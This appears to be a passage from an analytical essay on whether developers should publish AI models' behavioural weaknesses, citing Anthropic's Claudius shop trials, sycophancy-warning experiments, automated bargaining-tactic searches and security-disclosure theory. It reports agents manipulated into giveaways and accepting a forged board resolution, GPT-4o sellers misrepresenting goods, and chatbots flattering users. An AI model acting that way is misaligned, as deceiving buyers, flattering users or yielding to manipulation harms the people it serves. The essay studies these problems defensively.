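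The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. A second agent acted as its chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, giveaways by half, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. Yet the chief executive tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for leniency as it denied. One employee persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the organization had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Anthropic had deliberately added no new defenses against manipulation, so the results show the effect of better tools and models alone.

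Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* then tried the shop in their own newsroom, at Anthropic's invitation. According to the reporter's account in To Vima, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5 that it had been talked into buying for "marketing purposes". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reports that the shop lost more than $1,000 in three weeks and that both Claudius and its chief executive accepted a fake board resolution.

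The goods and losses were real, so this is better evidence that the model can be manipulated than any simulation. It is weaker evidence of how often customers would cheat, because the employees and reporters had permission to try, found it funny and risked nothing. A customer who forges a document to defraud an ordinary shop may face prosecution.

### Whether attackers need the publication

Anthropic's employees talked Claudius into losses before the company had published anything about it, so exploiting this weakness did not require publication. The reporters began about five months after the first account appeared, and they also succeeded. It is impossible to say whether publication helped them, because they faced a different version in a different office, and the employees may have known Claude unusually well.

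Customers could find the weakness because asking for a discount is obvious to try and a refusal leaves them no worse off. Someone who can automate the search may still find less obvious weaknesses. *EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that searches for sequences of emotions for a buyer agent to express while bargaining. It starts with random sequences, tries them in simulated negotiations and scores each by the money saved and the number of rounds. It then combines and alters the best ones to produce the next set to test. In tests with GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, the resulting tactics saved buyers more than bargaining without emotional instructions or with a single fixed emotion.

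An attacker with such a program needs access to the target model, or one that behaves like it, and must pay for many practice negotiations. The real target may also have instructions and spending limits that the practice version lacks. A published description could save some of this work, but the attacker would still have to test it against the product.

AI sellers can also find weaknesses to exploit without a human attacker's help. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which GPT-4o played both buyers and sellers. Sellers misrepresented the quality of their goods when customer ratings were the only check on them. The weakness lay in the market's rules rather than in one model's judgment. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved the claim false. This rule makes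 lying less profitable no matter how much the seller knows about the buyer's model.

Publication probably helps attackers most when the weakness is hard to guess and practice is expensive or risky. A large retailer can test which reply times win sales from AI agents, but a small business might never think to do this and could gain from reading that the first proposal usually wins. Someone planning a single large fraud who cannot rehearse against the target would also value a tested method. Publication adds little when the tactic is obvious, and most sellers already know to ask for more than they expect to get.

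These experiments and field tests offer only thin, indirect evidence of how many people would act on a publication. None compares attackers who had read about a weakness with those who had not. Marketers are a natural group to study because they have a clear reason to use findings about which sources or wordings AI models prefer. Anthropic expects that optimizing for AI agents' attention could become a powerful tool. To show that a particular publication caused exploitation, a researcher would have to compare product pages from before and after it appeared, and rule out that the sellers had learned the same thing from their own sales data.

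### Why sycophancy usually offers attackers less

A public warning that a chatbot agrees too readily is of little use to attackers, because flattery normally harms the chatbot's own user and a stranger has no obvious way to profit from that. The company that runs the chatbot is most likely to benefit from the flattery, since people tend to prefer agreeable models, but it can study its own product without waiting for a publication.

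A seller can profit from anchoring in an agent that spends money, because the seller chooses the opening figure and keeps whatever the agent overpays. The seller can also repeat the tactic with every customer who uses the same model. Even a 2% overpayment, which a single customer might never notice, comes to $20,000 on $1 million of sales.

Whom a weakness harms depends on the product as well as the tendency. Claudius's eagerness to please was close to sycophancy, but it benefited customers at the shop's expense. A developer that sells access to its model often cannot foresee every use, so it may rate a weakness as harmful only to the user even though some deployer has already connected the model to a bank account.

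## Estimating what users would gain from publication

Publishing a weakness protects users if someone who reads about it acts in a way that reduces harm. Researchers have tested part of this for sycophancy by warning people about a chatbot and then measuring how much it still influenced them. General warnings about flattery reduced that influence only slightly, while warnings about deliberate persuasion reduced it much more. Deployers may find the information more useful than users do, because deployers can change the product.

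### The harm from agreeable advice

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the *Science* study of personal advice that Stanford reported on. In its most realistic experiment, 800 people discussed a past conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. One version of the chatbot endorsed what they had done and the other disapproved. On seven-point scales, people who had talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about one point more in the right than those who had talked to the disapproving one. They were also about half a point less willing to repair the relationship by apologizing, improving the situation or changing their own behavior.

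The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single reply. An agreeable reply raised people's belief that they were in the right by 62% in one experiment and 43% in the other, and lowered their willingness to make amends by 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeable one.

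Some of this gap may come from the criticism rather than the flattery, because neither version was neutral. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. The researchers also measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, not their later behavior.

Two results from Cheng and colleagues bear on warnings. In one experiment, they told some readers that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Readers trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but it influenced them about as much. However, flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, so a warning that made a chatbot seem less objective might weaken its influence. Cheng and colleagues suggested trying transparency cues and AI literacy programs for this purpose.

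### A warning banner above the chat

Several of the same researchers then tested the idea in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict in an eight-turn chat. Everyone talked to the same version of GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable". The four groups differed only in the banner shown above the chat throughout. One group saw no banner, another saw a notice that the chatbot was AI, not human, and a third saw a warning that it "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The fourth saw the same warning, plus a sentence saying that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

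The researchers reported the results as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.18 for lower trust means there is about a 55% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the warning would report less trust than a randomly chosen person who did not. With no effect, the chance would be 50%. The table compares the two explicit warnings with no banner and gives 95% intervals for the last two outcomes.

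| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning plus its harms |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its capability | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

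The effects in the first four rows are statistically significant, and those in the last two are not. People thought less of the chatbot, but the warnings did not reliably change how they saw their own conduct or what they meant to do about it. The basic notice had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes.

Before collecting data, the researchers chose 0.15 as the smallest effect that would matter. They would call a label ineffective only if its 95% interval ruled out an improvement that large, and effective only if the interval excluded zero. Under this rule, the results for the explicit warnings are less conclusive than the paper's title suggests. Only the longer warning's effect on willingness to repair counts as ineffective. The other three results are inconclusive because their intervals include zero but have upper limits of 0.17 to 0.20.

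Judging from the margins of error that Cheng and colleagues published for their live chats, sycophancy raised people's belief that they were in the right by a *d* of roughly 0.6 and lowered their willingness to repair the conflict by roughly 0.26. The shorter warning's estimated effects would undo about an eighth of the first harm and a quarter of the second. At the favorable ends of the intervals, it would undo just under a third and about two thirds. The comparison is rough because it spans two experiments, but the warning probably can't undo most of the overconfidence. It might still usefully increase people's willingness to repair the conflict.

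Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and none of the banners reduced that feeling. People may also accept that a bias affects others while doubting that it affects them. Someone who believes they were right has little reason to think that a warning about being wrong applies to their own conversation.

The experiment used one model instructed to flatter, one conversation per person and one type of banner. It can't show whether people who see a warning every day learn to discount the model's advice or stop noticing the banner, or whether a warning that told them what to do would work better. Participants also had no other chatbot to use. Since the explicit warnings made people less inclined to come back, some of the benefit might appear only when users can switch to another chatbot.

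### Lessons and timely prompts

Other attempts to prepare users have had similar trouble. Ibrahim and colleagues cite Marvel and Ju (2026), who found that warning labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophantic AI produced in political discussions. They also cite Puppart and Aru (2025), who found that a short AI literacy lesson did not stop people from relying too much on ChatGPT's incorrect recommendations.

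More practical training did somewhat better. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people make rankings for survival problems, first alone and then with an AI assistant. The participants then received training in prompting, either general or focused on sycophancy, and tried again. After the training, the assistant repeated fewer of their wrong rankings. But their mistakes still affected its advice, which made the final answers worse.

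The gain to users is hard to estimate partly because they often don't recognize sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 12 of 24 participants noticed no difference between a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one. Many who did notice attributed the difference to their own prompts.

But people can resist a chatbot without recognizing what it is doing. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) tested a browser tool that warns users when a chatbot uses a manipulative tactic. 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use five such tactics, including flattery and favoring a particular brand. People without the tool followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations, while those warned at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. Neither a briefing beforehand nor warnings that required a written response significantly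 reduced the rate.

The timely warnings changed what people did without making them noticeably more aware of manipulation. Across all groups, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message. Participants overall flagged only 4% of sycophantic messages, although sycophancy was the tactic they complied with most often, at 77%. With about 30 people in each group, the size of the benefit is uncertain. The benefit also depended on software that monitored the conversation. A public notice doesn't provide that software, although a published description of a weakness could help someone build it.

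The banner lowered trust but did not clearly change people's behavior, and the dog changed behavior without raising awareness. So a developer that published a warning and surveyed users afterward about their trust or awareness could easily misjudge whether it helped.

### Warnings that reduced persuasion

Warnings have worked much better when the chatbot was trying to change someone's mind. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans in total. GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy in the first, and Grok 4.5 discussed 15 political questions in the second. The chatbots usually argued against the participant's starting position. Some participants first read a short warning that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present one side of an issue. Their opinions moved 48.1%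 less than those of participants who saw no warning (95% interval 36.8% to 59.5%).

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, found a reduction of similar size among 1,500 British adults. Without a label, their chatbot, built on GPT-5.6 Terra, shifted opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label modeled on European disclosure rules, the shift was 13.1 points. It fell to 6.3 points when a notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position to argue for and an order to hide its goal.

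The contrast with the sycophancy banner most likely arises because a persuasive chatbot contradicts users, who already have reasons to disagree and can use them once alerted. To resist a sycophantic chatbot, which tells them what they already believe, users would have to argue against themselves. In the British experiment, people who saw the chatbot's instructions reported more counterarguing, which fits this explanation. However, no experiment has tested the same warning against both kinds of chatbot, and the studies also differed in topics, models and measures.

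This means a developer deciding what to publish can't apply results from one kind of weakness to another. A warning that an agent's counterpart is trying to raise the price might help the human supervising the agent, much as a warning about persuasion does, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Whether a specific warning works better

The evidence on specific warnings is mixed, partly because "specific" can mean several things. In their second experiment, Orchinik and Rand gave one group the general warning and also told them which side the chatbot would argue for. The combined warning reduced the shift in opinion by 3.5 points, compared with 3.2 for the general warning alone. The difference was not significant, but each figure had a margin of error of more than three points, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage.

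By contrast, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that specifics mattered. ChatGPT argued for the mainstream economic view with 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. A notice that ChatGPT's training data favored the opposing political party, shown with a picture of OpenAI's chief executive beside a politician from that party, reduced persuasion by 28%. Notices that named the opposing party worked significantly better than a notice about bias in general.

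These results make sense if a warning helps by giving users information they don't already have. At least 98% of people in every group of the British experiment knew they were talking to an AI, so a label identifying it as one added almost nothing. In the American experiments, people who saw the general warning had already learned that a chatbot might be instructed to persuade them, and they could probably tell from the chatbot's first reply which side it was arguing for. The longer sycophancy banner described the harm in more detail, but it didn't help users tell whether the chatbot was flattering them at that moment.

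A published finding could provide different information, such as how often a particular model gives in when challenged and on which subjects. None of these experiments tested the most relevant kind of specific warning, one that gives a measured failure rate or identifies the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong.

Warnings can also do harm by making people reject good advice. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats and Republicans opposite things about ChatGPT's bias, and the effect did not differ significantly between the parties. The warning thus worked regardless of the direction of any real bias. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants entirely gave up a belief that most economists consider mistaken, but only 22.1% did so after the strongest warning.

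Sycophantic advice can still be better than none. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a standard model was measurably sycophantic, yet people who consulted it became more accurate on average when there was a right answer. People's choices also tended to converge after they consulted the AI, but less so with a more sycophantic version. A warning that led people to stop asking altogether could therefore harm them more than the flattery did. But a warning need not drive people away. Orchinik and Rand found that theirs halved persuasion without significantly reducing people's general trust in generative AI.

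All these experiments showed the notice directly to participants. A warning in a developer's technical report reaches only people who read it or hear about it, so its direct effect on ordinary users is probably smaller still.

### What deployers can correct

A company that builds a product on the model needs to read the warning only once. If it can then correct the weakness, all its customers benefit, even those who have never heard of sycophancy or anchoring.

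One promising correction for sycophancy is to rephrase a user's belief as a question. Dubois and colleagues found that this reduced sycophancy more reliably than instructing the model not to be sycophantic. Users can do the rephrasing themselves, but if a deployer has the software do it automatically before the model answers, users don't have to remember to do it or even know that the weakness exists.

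Anchoring has proved harder to remove by instruction. In the study by Lou and Sun that Jhang cites, stronger GPT models still anchored when told to ignore the anchor or to reason step by step. In the negotiations that Takenami and colleagues simulated, warning a buyer's model about the seller's tactic had mixed results.

Jhang tested a method in which the model gives five estimates instead of one and weights each by its likelihood. The result is their weighted average. People's judgments sometimes improve when they make several guesses and average them. But a model writes its five estimates in a single reply, so each can influence the next.

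The method weakened anchoring in Qwen3-8B but strengthened it in gpt-oss-120b. Even Qwen3-8B's corrected answers were on average about 1.3 times as high after an anchor 50% above the true value as after an anchor one-third below it. A deployer that read about the success with Qwen3-8B and applied the method to gpt-oss-120b could have increased the anchoring it was trying to remove.

The method also had side effects on other tasks. On problems about how likely something was given new evidence, Qwen3-8B's average error rose by about 0.65 percentage points. In another test, Jhang told gpt-oss-120b that an event had happened and then asked how likely it was. Its answers were 10.7 points further from certainty when it had to give five estimates. Follow-up tests suggested that asking for weights caused most of the added error. The request raised three kinds of error by 2 to 4 points, whereas using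 the weights in the average changed them by less than 0.1 point. To avoid most of this error, a deployer would therefore have to stop asking for weights, not just leave them out of the average.

It may be more dependable to keep the number away from the model. Jhang cites Christian and Mazor (2026), who distinguish telling a model to ignore information from preventing it from seeing the information. A negotiating product could ask the model to value an item from its description, record that value, and only then reveal the seller's price. An honest seller's price might be useful evidence, which the first valuation would lack. The product could therefore let the model revise its valuation after seeing the price, but require a person to approve any increase above a fixed amount.

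To use these measures, a deployer needs to know that the model anchors, roughly how strongly, and in which situations. The deployer needs an exact script that reliably makes the model overpay only to test whether the correction works.

### Buyers and researchers

Switching to another model is sometimes easier than repairing the first one. In Jhang's tests, Qwen3-8B was still far more anchored after the five-estimate correction than GPT-6.1 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5 were without any correction. A buyer who saw those results could avoid much of the problem by switching, although the larger models might cost more or might not run on the buyer's own computers, if the buyer requires that.

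Individual buyers may not want to switch away from a sycophantic model. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated agreeable replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more inclined to return to the chatbot that gave them. Ibrahim and colleagues report the same preference in their earlier work, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), even though sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction with their real social interactions. Their explicit banners made people slightly less willing to return, which is some evidence that information can counter this preference.

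The two sides disagree about how far this preference distorts the market. Cheng and colleagues think that market forces alone are unlikely to fix sycophancy, because it encourages people to keep using a product. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* reports little evidence that market forces or users' choices push models toward more damaging forms of sycophancy. An employer or a clinic choosing a model for other people may be a better audience for a published comparison, since it bears some of the consequences of bad advice and isn't the one being flattered. None of these studies tested whether such buyers would act on a comparison.

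The gain for researchers is easier to see, because later studies have reused published material. Jhang took 30 of the 50 anchoring questions in the main test of the five-estimate method from SynAnchors, a set that Huang and colleagues had released. Ibrahim and colleagues reused the sycophantic chatbot and the outcome questions from the *Science* study, so the effect of their banners can be compared with the harm that study measured. If the original researchers had told only the developers, outsiders would have had to rebuild these tests before they could check a proposed remedy.

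## Deciding between secrecy and publication

A developer that has measured a weakness and estimated who would gain from knowing about it still has to decide whether to publish it. People who favor publication often quote a rule from computer security that there is no security through obscurity, meaning that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on attackers not knowing how it works or fails. The rule began with military codes, and its original scope was narrower than the slogan suggests.

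### What Kerckhoffs wanted to keep secret

Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, published in January 1883, listed six requirements for a cipher that many army officers could use for years. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and could fall into the enemy's hands without causing trouble. The third was that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. A key is a word, number or other information that turns a general method into one group's private code.

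Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the equipment, such as tables, codebooks and machines. He objected to it because, if many people carry a codebook, the enemy may capture it in any battle one of them fights in, even if nobody is disloyal. He also defended publishing weaknesses. French scholars were recommending wartime ciphers that he thought an experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He promised readers a new method for breaking some of the most common ciphers, and wrote that exposing the problem did not make him a bad citizen.

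CITP's *Security by Obscurity*, a blog post from a technology policy center at Princeton, gives two reasons why a key makes a better secret than a method. People can use different keys at different times and places, so the damage is limited if one leaks. They can also calculate how hard a randomly chosen key is to guess, but nobody can predict this for a method. Armies sometimes have to hide the method anyway, because they can't encrypt a troopship and can only conceal its route.

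A behavioral tendency differs from both a design and a key. Nobody designed the hypothetical purchasing assistant to follow the seller's price, and a diagram of its architecture would not show that it does. The assistant's owner can't replace the tendency after a leak, as they could a key. Every customer's copy shares it, and nobody can calculate how many attempts a stranger would need to notice it. It therefore fails both of CITP's tests for a good secret, and a deployer should build its product as if sellers already knew about it. But Kerckhoffs's principle only covers what designers should assume about an enemy, and doesn't require them to publish what the enemy may not yet know.

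### When disclosure helps security

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire tried to explain how computer experts could be right that there is no security through obscurity while soldiers were also right that loose lips sink ships. He distinguished four cases based on how much disclosure helps attackers, by revealing something they would otherwise have missed, and how much it helps defenders, by teaching them a fix or alerting more of them.

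| | Defenders learn little | Defenders learn a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers learn little** | Public domain: disclosure changes little | Open source: disclosure improves security |
| **Attackers learn a lot** | Military: secrecy improves security | Information sharing: the result depends on which effect is larger |

A hidden defense works best against a first attack, and loses its value if attackers can probe it easily and learn from each attempt. In *Response to comments on Security and Obscurity* (2004), posted to a mailing list of security specialists, Swire identified three features that often distinguish computer attacks from physical ones: attackers make many attempts, learn from each one, and talk to each other.

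All three apply to a chatbot that anyone can query. A person can try dozens of wordings in an afternoon and post the best one online, and a failed attempt usually has no consequences, although a developer that notices may close the account. The defenders also fit Swire's description of when disclosure helps them most. They are numerous, nobody can reach only the friendly ones, and nobody can order them all to adopt a defense. Under Swire's model, keeping a public chatbot's weakness secret usually delays attackers only briefly.

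The argument is weaker for an agent that strangers seldom meet. A seller who gets one chance to negotiate with a company's private purchasing agent can't learn by repetition, unless the company built the agent on a public model that the seller can practice on. The open-source case also assumes that disclosure leads to better defenses. Outsiders can fix a program if they have its code, but if a model runs on its developer's servers, they can't retrain it and can only change the products around it. Swire himself, announcing his work in *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), concluded that both slogans are often wrong.

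Barry Fitzgerald, a reader on the mailing list, thought Swire had exaggerated the contrast. He wrote that free-software advocates want disclosure of programs that people receive and use, and that someone who never distributes a program owes nobody an explanation of it. By that reasoning, users have a claim to know the weaknesses of a deployed model, but not those of a prototype inside a laboratory. Their claim rests on their dependence on the product, so it still holds if attackers also benefit from disclosure, though it may be outweighed if attackers benefit a great deal.

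### Two reasons for doubt

Rescorla (2004) argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* that if a well-meaning researcher finds a software bug and tells no one, there is no reason to expect break-ins from it until attackers find it themselves or someone discloses it. If attackers rarely find the same bugs as researchers, finding and publishing bugs may do little good, and it takes time that researchers could spend on other security work. A critic replied that, in his experience, different people do tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla answered that how often this happens was an open question that needed more study.

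Rediscovery has probably become more common since then. *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by Melissa Hathaway, which describes AI models finding exploitable software flaws at unprecedented speed and scale. Those flaws are in code, but programs can also search for ways to manipulate a model, as the experiments with automated bargaining tactics showed.

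Rescorla's argument is weaker for model behavior than for software. An undiscovered software bug usually does no harm, but a sycophantic chatbot misleads people who have never heard of sycophancy, and a model that is swayed by high opening prices can overpay even when the seller doesn't know the buyer is a model. Secrecy doesn't prevent these harms. The argument fits better when the weakness is triggered only by an odd phrase that nobody would type by accident.

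In February 2019, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, because people might use it to mass-produce fake reviews and news. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security, and its critics used ideas from the same field to argue for immediate release. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought that both sides had borrowed too freely from computer security.

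Shevlane and Dafoe pointed out that a software patch is often easy to write, removes the fault completely and reaches users automatically. AI misuse often exploits ordinary social life, which is harder to change. Criminals who used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, relied on people's habit of recognizing one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Mechanical locks can be similarly hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software vulnerabilities does.

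They also wrote that publication most helps attackers who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. Hardly any attackers fit that description for a tactic as obvious as opening high, but many may fit it for a long sequence of messages that a computer search has tuned against one model. Publishing the exact messages would help even more attackers, since copying them takes no skill.

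Their pessimism only partly applies here. They were writing about research that gives people new abilities, such as generating convincing text, whereas a report on an anchored purchasing agent describes a defect in a product. In an appendix on unintended harms, they note that fixing the technology itself can remedy a defect, and that researchers might delay publication until they have fixed it.

Deciding whether to publish a weakness is harder when a full fix is unlikely. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that the lack of a good defense weakens the case for publication, and that telling users to decide for themselves does not empower them if they have no good options. *Securing AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that because vendors often cannot or will not fully repair machine-learning systems,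 users have to do more to protect themselves, so disclosures should inform them and their security staff as well as the vendor.

Secrecy and publication can each be right, depending on what the reader can do. A deployer can have its agent estimate an item's value before seeing the seller's price, so a warning helps the deployer even if nobody can fix the model. A person talking to a flattering chatbot has fewer remedies, and the warning banners tested so far helped little. CSET adds that attacks on machine learning tend to be brittle and to do less damage in practice than in the laboratory. But some of the obstacles it mentions, such as varied lighting and noisy data transmission, do not hinder someone typing to a chatbot.

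### What happened when people published software flaws

Publishing a vulnerability seems to make software companies patch it sooner. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) combined records from SecurityFocus and CERT, a center that coordinates vulnerability reports. They estimated that a vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment once the vulnerability was public. For example, if a vendor has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any day, the average wait is 100 days. If the chance rises to 2.5%, the average wait falls to 40 days.

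Vendors also responded faster to severe vulnerabilities and more slowly to those that CERT had not disclosed. A second public data set gave consistent results. Because the study did not choose at random which vulnerabilities were published, some of the difference in response speed may come from the kinds of vulnerability that people chose to publish.

Publication also leads attackers to act sooner. In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) compared vulnerabilities announced to everyone at once with those first reported privately. They matched a national vulnerability database with 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems at 960 firms (figures from their LSE Business Review post). The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to Bhattacharya's seminar summary of the paper.

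After full disclosure, attacks spread faster, reached more of the firms and were more likely to begin on any given day, but the total number of attacks was about the same. Attacks started and ended sooner, which the researchers take as a sign that firms put countermeasures in place earlier. *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume* (Ransbotham and Mitra, 2013), an earlier analysis, had found slightly fewer attacks in total. The two researchers therefore do not conclude that private reporting is better. However, they used alerts to count attacks rather than measure damage, and an attack that arrives before a firm is ready may do more damage than a later one.

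The first finding probably applies to AI models too, though the size of the effect will probably differ. AI companies also dislike having their models' faults publicly known, and may give a published fault more attention. But retraining a model takes longer than correcting a line of code, and if vendors act fastest on the faults they consider severe, they may leave a tendency to flatter users until last.

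Publication probably brings attacks forward when the weakness is hard to guess. Whether it also ends them sooner depends on the remedy. In software, countermeasures ended the attacks. A developer can fix a model on its own servers for every user at once, which most software developers cannot do, but people who have downloaded an open model may run the old version for years. If no remedy exists, publication still brings attacks forward but does not help end them. No study has measured these effects for behavioral weaknesses, and doing so would be difficult because an attack can look like ordinary behavior, such as a seller opening with a high price.

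Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure sped up attacks more in periods when many vulnerabilities became public, perhaps because defenders had too much to do. A developer that releases a model and announces a dozen weaknesses on the same day could overload its deployers in the same way.

### A calculation for the purchasing assistant

Suppose users of the hypothetical purchasing assistant together lose $100,000 a month because sellers habitually start with high prices. Sellers who learned of the weakness and exploited it would cost them another $200,000 a month. The developer needs six months to fix the model. If it publishes now, the warning prevents 10% of the ordinary losses, but deliberate exploitation starts sooner.

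Net benefit = (share of user losses avoided × monthly user losses × months the weakness lasts) − (monthly attack losses × months by which publication brings attacks forward)

If attackers would have found the weakness by themselves about a week later, or 0.25 months, publication comes out slightly ahead:

(0.10 × $100,000 × 6) − ($200,000 × 0.25) = $60,000 − $50,000 = $10,000

If they would have needed a month, it does much worse:

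$60,000 − ($200,000 × 1) = −$140,000

The two sides balance at 0.3 months, or about nine days, because $200,000 times 0.3 is $60,000. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time and otherwise keeps the 0.25 months.

| Change to the invented example | Losses avoided | Losses added | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $60,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Attackers already know | $60,000 | $0 | $60,000 |
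| Attackers would never have found it | $60,000 | $1,200,000 | −$1,140,000 |
| The fix takes two months, with or without publication | $20,000 | $50,000 | −$30,000 |
| Publication brings the fix forward from six months to five | $350,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Nobody acts on the warning | $0 | $50,000 | −$50,000 |
| Nobody acts on the warning, but the fix comes a month sooner | $300,000 | $50,000 | $250,000 |

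An early fix can weaken or strengthen the case for publication, depending on whether publication caused it. If the developer would have finished in two months anyway, a warning has less time to help, and the break-even point falls to 0.1 months, or three days. But if publication makes the developer finish a month sooner, users avoid a month of both ordinary losses and attacks. In this example, that is worth $300,000, far more than the warning itself. Pressure on the developer can therefore justify publication even when users ignore the warning, as long as it speeds up the fix.

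The formula is also biased toward secrecy in one respect, because it doesn't count any losses from deliberate attacks that a warning might prevent. If a warning also prevented 10% of those losses, the net benefit of publication would rise by $120,000 over the six months. In the case where attackers needed a month, publication would then result in a net loss of $20,000 instead of $140,000.

A developer could rarely estimate the attackers' delay to within a few days, so a small positive or negative result means little. The calculation is more useful for identifying which number matters. Here that number is the delay, so it would be worth paying a few testers who don't know about the weakness to negotiate with the assistant, and timing how long they take to find it.

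### Secrecy for a limited time

There is a good case for secrecy when a fix is on its way, attackers are unlikely to find the weakness first, and users could do little with a warning. A developer that waits can still publish next month, so a mistaken delay leads to a few weeks of avoidable losses. Publishing by mistake can't be undone, and it may give a working method to people who would never have found one.

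An essay from CERIAS, a security center at Purdue University, defends this kind of secrecy, although its author had helped spread the slogan against obscurity. The essay argues that obscurity provides some security because it makes attackers do more work, and that some flaws pose little danger to the public until someone publishes them with a method of attack. Secrecy becomes a problem when a system's owner tries to suppress a known flaw indefinitely.

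Some experts told Kerckhoffs that a military cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders soon go out of date. He answered that some information stays valuable for longer, and that once the enemy has solved one message, it can instantly read every other message in the same key. A model's weakness can also be reused, because a seller who discovers it can exploit it with every customer who uses that model. Temporary secrecy therefore needs an end date and a way to end it early if there are signs of exploitation.

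### Embarrassment and security

One argument for publishing a weakness is that people who are already losing money or getting bad advice because of it can't protect themselves if they haven't heard of it. Buyers also can't compare models on faults that each developer keeps to itself. Publication puts pressure on the developer and lets outsiders check whether a promised fix works. In *To Disclose or Not?*, Nizovtsev and Thursby used game theory to show that publishing a vulnerability in full can be a rational strategy even for people who only want to minimize their own losses, and they found conditions under which society benefits as well.

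A developer may also have its own reasons to keep a weakness secret. In a follow-up paper, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire also considers how disclosure affects the organization that holds the information. The abstract, reproduced in Shostack's *Swire on Disclosure, Redux*, treats this effect as largely independent of the effect on security. A secret can therefore be good for a company and bad for its customers' safety. Bad publicity about a model can reduce its developer's sales, while users bear many of the losses from the weakness. This gives the developer a motive to describe an embarrassing finding as dangerous, and outsiders can't easily check the claim because the developer withholds the evidence.

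A developer that keeps a weakness secret for security reasons, rather than to avoid embarrassment, should be able to say who would exploit it, what they would gain, what they would learn from publication that they could not find by using the product, and when the fix is due. If those answers are too sensitive to publish, the developer can give them in confidence to an outside evaluator. It would struggle to say who would exploit a model's ordinary flattery of users, because there is usually no attacker.

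Harsh publicity may also lead companies to stop looking for weaknesses, if a company that tests its models carefully and reports the results looks worse than one that never tests. This is a reason to judge developers on how they respond to a weakness as well as on whether their models have one, but it doesn't excuse them from informing users.

Openness does not help everyone equally. Mitra and Ransbotham caution that weaker, poorer or less sophisticated people may bear more of the consequences of a disclosure decision. A large retailer's engineers can read a technical warning and change its purchasing agent within days, while a shop owner using the same model may never see the warning. This is a reason to send small deployers plain instructions along with the technical finding.

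### How the answer differs by weakness

These considerations lead to different choices for different weaknesses, even within one model.

| Weakness | What attackers would learn | What defenders could do | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|---|
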